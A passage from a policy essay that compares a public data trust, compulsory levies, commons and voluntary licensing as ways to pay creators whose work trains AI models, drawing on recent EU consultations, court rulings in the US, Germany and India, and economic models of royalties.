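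The Southampton trust would give a licence to every developer that met the conditions. It could negotiate the price, but because it couldn't refuse a licence, someone else would have to set the price if the two sides disagreed. Chan and colleagues' trust, by contrast, could withhold a licence until a developer accepted limits on how it released its model.

The European Commission has not chosen between these approaches. On 29 September 2026, it announced a consultation in *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. The consultation covered the use of copyrighted content in AI, along with piracy, payments to musicians and scientific research, and closed on 3 November. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that the Commission was considering only "targeted" changes to the law.

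EU governments are pressing for faster action. On 20 November, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, asked for a legislative proposal, as Hesse reported in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). A later report, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), put the number of countries at 13. The governments agree that AI companies should pay creators, but that leaves open whether the payment should come from a levy or from licences.

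According to Cornelißen, the Commission had no draft by late November and planned a package for the second quarter of 2027 that would touch on copyright. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it, so creators are unlikely to receive any money from a European levy before 2028.

### Licences that owners can refuse

Many creators object even to compulsory schemes that would pay them. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, bases its position on the constitutional protection of property. It argues that owning a work includes deciding whether anyone may use or alter it. It therefore wants developers to get consent or a licence before training on a work, instead of leaving owners to opt out.

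This argument is serious because payment doesn't answer every objection. A novelist may not want a company to train a model on her books at any price, but India's plan would pay her and let the company do it anyway.

Owners can license their work directly, as News Corp did in 2024 when it agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism. They can also license it collectively, through a society that offers one licence for all its members' work. Collective licensing lowers the cost of making deals, and it can remain voluntary if members may keep their work out.

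However, the organisations that defend consent don't rely on the market alone. Initiative Urheberrecht also wants payment for AI output, clear labels on it, and procedural changes that would help creators enforce their rights in court. GEMA (2026), the German collecting society for music, told a parliamentary hearing that developers had mostly trained on creators' work without permission or payment, and asked for rules on both training and output. These organisations and Open Future would both accept a charge on AI companies, but they disagree about whether paying it should entitle a company to train on everything in public view.

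The European Parliament leaned towards licensing in its resolution of March 2026. It called for fair payment and voluntary collective licences, and rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat fee. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission. On 1 December, members adopted a recommendation that an EU strategy on AI and culture should put human creativity first, as Schlinger reports in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (2026). The vote was 21 in favour with three abstentions, which suggests it was held in a committee rather than the full Parliament.

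The developers of GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, rely on consent alone. They use only licensed data and share income with the data's owners. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, an analysis on the publisher's legal blog, describes the result as a levy recreated by contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the largest commercial developers, which earn most of the revenue that would make such a scheme worthwhile, have no reason to join.

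An owner's refusal to license a work has little effect if developers may train on it anyway. The trust's authorisation rule is meant to address this problem, and voluntary licensing would also need an enforceable law.

The table compares the trust with the three alternatives.

| | Public data trust | Governed commons | Compulsory payment | Voluntary licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls access** | A national board | The group that builds or holds the dataset | The legislature, which opens works to developers that pay | Each owner, or a society that the owner has joined |
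| **Who pays** | Commercial developers, from revenue | Usually donors and volunteers; Huang and Siddarth would add developers | Commercial developers, from revenue or for output | Developers that sign a licence |
| **Who receives** | Funds for creators and the wider public | Everyone who may use the data | Rightholders, and in some plans libraries and open projects | Owners who sign a licence |
| **Can owners refuse?** | Partly: some would opt in, but a new law could cover ordinary web pages | Yes, before they release work under an open licence | India: no. Open Future: only through access controls. Germany: yes | Yes |
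| **Position in December 2026** | Never built | Working datasets exist | Stalled in India, under discussion in the EU | In use, mostly between large companies |

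## Where the proposals part: leverage, payment and control

Supporters of the trust, of levies and of voluntary licences largely agree on what is going wrong. They disagree about whether a public body can withhold data that developers need, whether payment protects creators, and whether control of data gives control of models.

### Withholding data that anyone can copy

Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that data generated by models might weaken the trust. Later evidence supports a milder version of that worry. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare ordinary web text with synthetic text, which is text generated by another model. When data was plentiful, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones became as good at predicting text as models trained only on ordinary pages, and did so five to ten times faster.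 Rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage, and synthetic textbooks alone did noticeably worse. Developers therefore still need human writing, partly as raw material for rephrasing, but they can get more out of each page.

Human feedback data looks easier to replace, at least in mathematics and programming. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check, without worked solutions written by people. But R1-Zero started from a model that DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

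Leading companies mostly keep their data mixtures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much those companies would lose without the commons. The trust could estimate this by training two otherwise identical models, one with its collection and one with only the data a developer could gather alone. If the two performed about equally well, the trust would have little to bargain with.

Scraping has meanwhile become harder. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of about 14,000 web domains by Longpre and colleagues, tracked the instructions that sites give to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. In one year, new restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. Crawlers can ignore sites' instructions, but in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for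 about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

These barriers make scraping more expensive, which ought to help anyone who sells licences. They help the trust only if site owners give it access, and an owner that can keep crawlers out can also sell its data directly, as News Corp did. The barriers also don't affect the copies that developers already have.

Computing power is easier to control than data. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators can detect large data centres, count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that only a few companies make the chips. Hausenloy and colleagues pointed out that data has the opposite properties. One leaked copy of the trust's dataset could supply every developer in the world, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one chip's computing power. A company that the trust turned away could also put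 questions to a licensed competitor's model and train on the answers.

The trust would have more power over new work, since nobody can copy next year's journalism before it's written. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) argues that AI stays valuable only with a continuing supply of fresh, informative data, but adds that economists can't yet measure the importance of that supply well. If it proves very important, the trust should spend less effort on collecting the old web and more on signing up people who are still producing work.

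### The price of a licence when training is free

A developer that may lawfully train on scraped data will pay a licensor only for what scraping can't provide.

Suppose the trust's data is no better than a developer's own but would save it $50 million in collection and cleaning. Suppose too that scraping carries a 10% risk of a $1.5 billion payout, the amount Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a claim over pirated books. The licence is then worth up to $200 million to the developer, which is the $50 million saved plus 10% of $1.5 billion. If the courts declare scraping lawful, the licence is worth $50 million, however much the developer earns. Court rulings could therefore greatly change how much the trust can charge, even in cases about a single publisher.

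American courts haven't settled the question. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training on them. The judges disagreed on whether pirated sources defeat a fair use defence and whether a flood of AI-written books counts as harm to the market for human ones, according to *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. The judge in Anthropic's case said such a flood doesn't count if the new books don't copy anyone's text. The judge in Meta's case thought it could count, but the plaintiffs hadn't produced the evidence. His theory of harm is close to Chan and colleagues' worry about cheap content, so an American court that accepted that theory would strengthen the trust considerably.

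The first American appeal ruling went against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a finding that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by building a legal search tool from material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

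The ruling probably has limited reach, because it rests on a case that differs from that of a chatbot trained on novels in at least three ways. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool didn't generate text, that the summaries involved little creativity, and that Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters.

The New York Times's case against OpenAI is a closer match. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were awaiting a ruling in early November. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, told the court that robust markets for training licences already exist and that harm to them should count against OpenAI. If the judge accepts this argument, every licence sold would make unlicensed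 training harder to defend, so a working trust would strengthen its legal position as it grew.

European courts have also reached mixed results. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a survey from February, describes two German rulings. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, because users could get the lyrics back out. A Hamburg appeal court held that the exception for text and data mining covered LAION, a non-profit that makes image datasets. The Hamburg case had gone to a further appeal by then. The Hamburg ruling could help the trust gather data, but it concerned a non-profit and doesn't show that the trust could sell commercial licences for that data.

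In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles until its copyright suit was decided. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, explains his reasoning. Storing articles for training engaged ANI's copyright, but it appeared to fall within an exception for "private or personal use, including research", even for a commercial company. OpenAI had taken the articles from a free public website, and ANI hadn't shown that it lost subscribers or sales. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but didn't.

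The decision is provisional, and the suit continues to trial. ANI has appealed, arguing that the exception doesn't allow commercial exploitation on this scale. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that a two-judge bench listed the appeal for 5 December.

The judge also said it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan. ANI alone had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, so a hundred similar deals would cost $750 million. This is a good argument against making developers negotiate with every publisher, but a much weaker one against a trust that offers a single licence, or against the blanket licence that the Indian government's committee proposed.

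A legislature could also require authorisation for training that copyright law allows. But if the courts have already declared such training lawful, the legislature would have to take a freedom away from developers who rely on it, and those developers would have more reason to resist than to bargain.

### Models trained abroad

A country that controls access to data can most easily regulate copying on its own territory, so a developer can avoid its rules by training elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, for example, the court had no copyright claim to decide about training outside the UK.

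The Delhi judge took a broader view, treating storage on foreign servers as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles from India, so Indian law could apply. OpenAI challenged this in a filing on 21 November. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), the company argues that merely accessing content isn't infringement and that its training took place entirely outside India. If it wins, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts.

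A charge on sales avoids the problem. If a developer sold $2 billion of AI services in India, a 1% charge would raise $20 million wherever it had trained the model. The tax authority would need the company's sales records, but not records of the training. This is the main practical advantage of Open Future's plan over a national trust.

But a percentage of revenue raises nothing from users who don't pay, and the Delhi judge noted that many Indian users of ChatGPT don't. A country with many users and few subscribers would receive little money even if AI displaced a lot of local work.

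Chan and colleagues' authorisation rule could also reach foreign models if it applied when a company released a model in the country. The trust would then have to verify training in a foreign data centre. If the company refused to cooperate, the country's main sanction would be to block the model and do without it. The United States could make that threat more credibly than most countries because a developer that left would lose a huge market.

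### Whether payment protects creators

Chan and colleagues predicted lost traffic and lost work before anyone had measured much of either. Peukert reviews the studies that followed. Activity on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. On freelance platforms, demand and earnings fell for translation, writing and graphic design, but demand for AI-related coding on one platform grew by 24%. The harm is real but uneven, which supports directing money to particular trades.

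Peukert also cites evidence that creators produce less after they learn that developers train on their work. To decide what to do about it, he built an economic model that weighs the interests of creators, AI companies and users. In the model, data makes AI more valuable, companies charge users for it, and any royalties pay for new works after administrative costs. He then compared four legal rules:

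1. An exception that lets developers train for free.
2. The same exception with a right for owners to opt out.
3. A market in which developers need each owner's permission.
4. A statutory licence, which lets developers use everything at a royalty that a public authority sets.

In Peukert's model, the statutory licence did best under most of the assumptions he tried, because it keeps the existing stock of data available and still gives people a reason to create. The exception with an opt-out, which resembles the EU's current rule, looked worst because it shrinks the stock without paying for anything new. Peukert put the model online so that others could change the assumptions, which helps because the result depends on several quantities that nobody knows well.

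Two of his conclusions raise problems for the public data trust. Users, rather than AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties, so the trust would partly move money from the public to creators. Because his aim is to encourage future work, he also sees no economic reason to pay for old works as such. A retired illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image model would have no claim to payment under this reasoning, while Chan and colleagues would want the fund to consider her.

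Peukert's model also doesn't measure the trust's distinctive benefit, the power to set conditions on AI models. In his model, refusing a licence would look mainly wasteful, because someone would go without useful data. Readers who care mostly about creative output should find his case for a statutory licence persuasive, but they can't use it to judge whether a power of refusal is worth having.

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. They model a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' pictures and AI-generated ones. Two creators, one better than the other, supply all the training data. Customers choose between buying a picture that may not match their taste and generating one that does. The platform sets both prices, and creators who don't earn enough to cover their costs leave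 and take their data with them.

Illustrative values in the paper's equations show how the result arises. Suppose the platform has 1,000 customers, who each value an AI picture at $70. They value the weaker illustrator's picture at up to $60 and the stronger one's at up to $80, depending on how well it suits their taste. Illustrators receive half the revenue from their pictures. If the platform has to pay for data, it also splits half of its AI revenue equally between the two illustrators. The weaker illustrator needs $2,500 to stay.

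| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $50 | $75 |
| Price of an AI picture | $70 | $70 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $2,500 | $16,625 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $7,500 | $18,500 |
| Platform's income | $52,000 | $35,125 |

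If the platform doesn't pay for data, it can't let the weaker illustrator's sales disappear, because she would leave and its AI would get worse. It therefore keeps the price of pictures at $50, the highest price at which she still earns $2,500. Once she receives a share of AI revenue, she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of illustrators' pictures to $75 and push most customers towards AI, which brings in more per sale.

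Both illustrators are better off, and so is the economy as a whole, since more customers get what they want. But customers keep less of the benefit, and the weaker illustrator now supplies training data instead of selling pictures. As the AI improves, the stronger one eventually loses her sales too, though her income keeps rising.

This mechanism would mostly not apply to a public trust. The trust wouldn't set the price of an illustrator's commissions, so it couldn't raise that price to steer customers towards AI. The illustrator would also have little to lose by accepting a royalty, because the protection that payment removes in the model is already missing from the open web. Even if she stops posting, she can't take back the pictures that developers have copied. The model fits better where a platform both sells creators' work and runs its own AI. A trust that licensed data to such a platform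 might produce the effect that Luo and colleagues describe.

Their broader point, that protecting income is different from protecting work, does apply to the trust. If the trust wants people to keep drawing, a royalty they receive whether or not they draw won't achieve that. Grants for new work, as under the arts council that Chan and Bradley suggested, would encourage drawing more directly. A pilot fund could test this by giving some illustrators grants and others royalties, then counting what each group published over the next few years.

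### Paying millions of owners

Peukert expects a market for individual licences to be fragmented. Bargaining with so many owners costs too much, so developers will deal with a few large ones. Collective licensing is the usual remedy, but Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, expressed doubts about it in 2026. One problem is the size of the payments. If the $170 million from the 1% royalty on Anthropic's quarterly revenue discussed earlier went equally to a billion works, each would earn 17 cents, often less than the cost of finding its owner.

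Defenders of collective licensing can reply that collecting societies already divide small sums by formula, and that software can do much of the matching. Peukert gives the example of YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets owners block it or earn money from it. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and owners chose to earn money in more than 90% of them.

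Content ID's task is easier, however, because it looks for a recognisable song in a particular video, whereas an AI picture usually can't be traced to a particular photograph. A collecting society could instead pay according to what went into the training data, but developers would have to disclose it. Peukert recommends systematic disclosure of training data, retraining and royalty payments, which would help show whether collective payment can work at a tolerable cost.

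A statutory licence makes part of the problem easier, because developers could train before anyone had identified every owner, and payments could be held until owners came forward. A fund run like an arts council wouldn't need to trace owners at all.

### From the data to the model

Even a trust with valuable data and a fair way to share the money might not control what developers build. The Choral Data Trust was a small experiment at the Serpentine, a London art gallery, in which 15 choirs agreed to let recordings of their singing train an AI model. The choirs had a say over the data but didn't gain control over how others would later use the model.

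This happens because a trained model is separate from its data. A choir that withdraws its recordings can affect the next model but not the existing one. Under some court rulings, copyright in the data might extend to the model. The Munich court held that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in OpenAI's models, which would give songwriters a claim over the models themselves. But this only helps owners whose work a model has memorised. The Delhi judge found no evidence of memorisation in ANI's case, and distinguished the German ruling partly because ordinary prompts in that case had produced the lyrics word for word.

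Chan and colleagues would instead write audits and access limits into the licence, so the trust could enforce a contract without proving that the model contained anybody's work. The choirs' experience is therefore a reason to negotiate terms for the model before handing over the data, but it doesn't show that such terms would fail.

The contract gives the trust limited power over a developer that breaks it. The trust can't take back what a model has learned, and cutting off access to old data would do the developer little harm. The trust could refuse to supply new data, or grant licences that expire each year and cover selling the model as well as training it. If the developer had already published the model's weights for anyone to download, even a court order to stop selling the model would come too late to limit its use.

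The trust would therefore need a legislature to back its conditions with fines or a ban on sales. A legislature willing to do that could impose audits and access limits on developers without a trust first collecting the web. Holding the data would still help the trust keep test questions and personal information out of models, but it would add very little to a cap on requests, which a regulator could write and enforce without seeing any training data.
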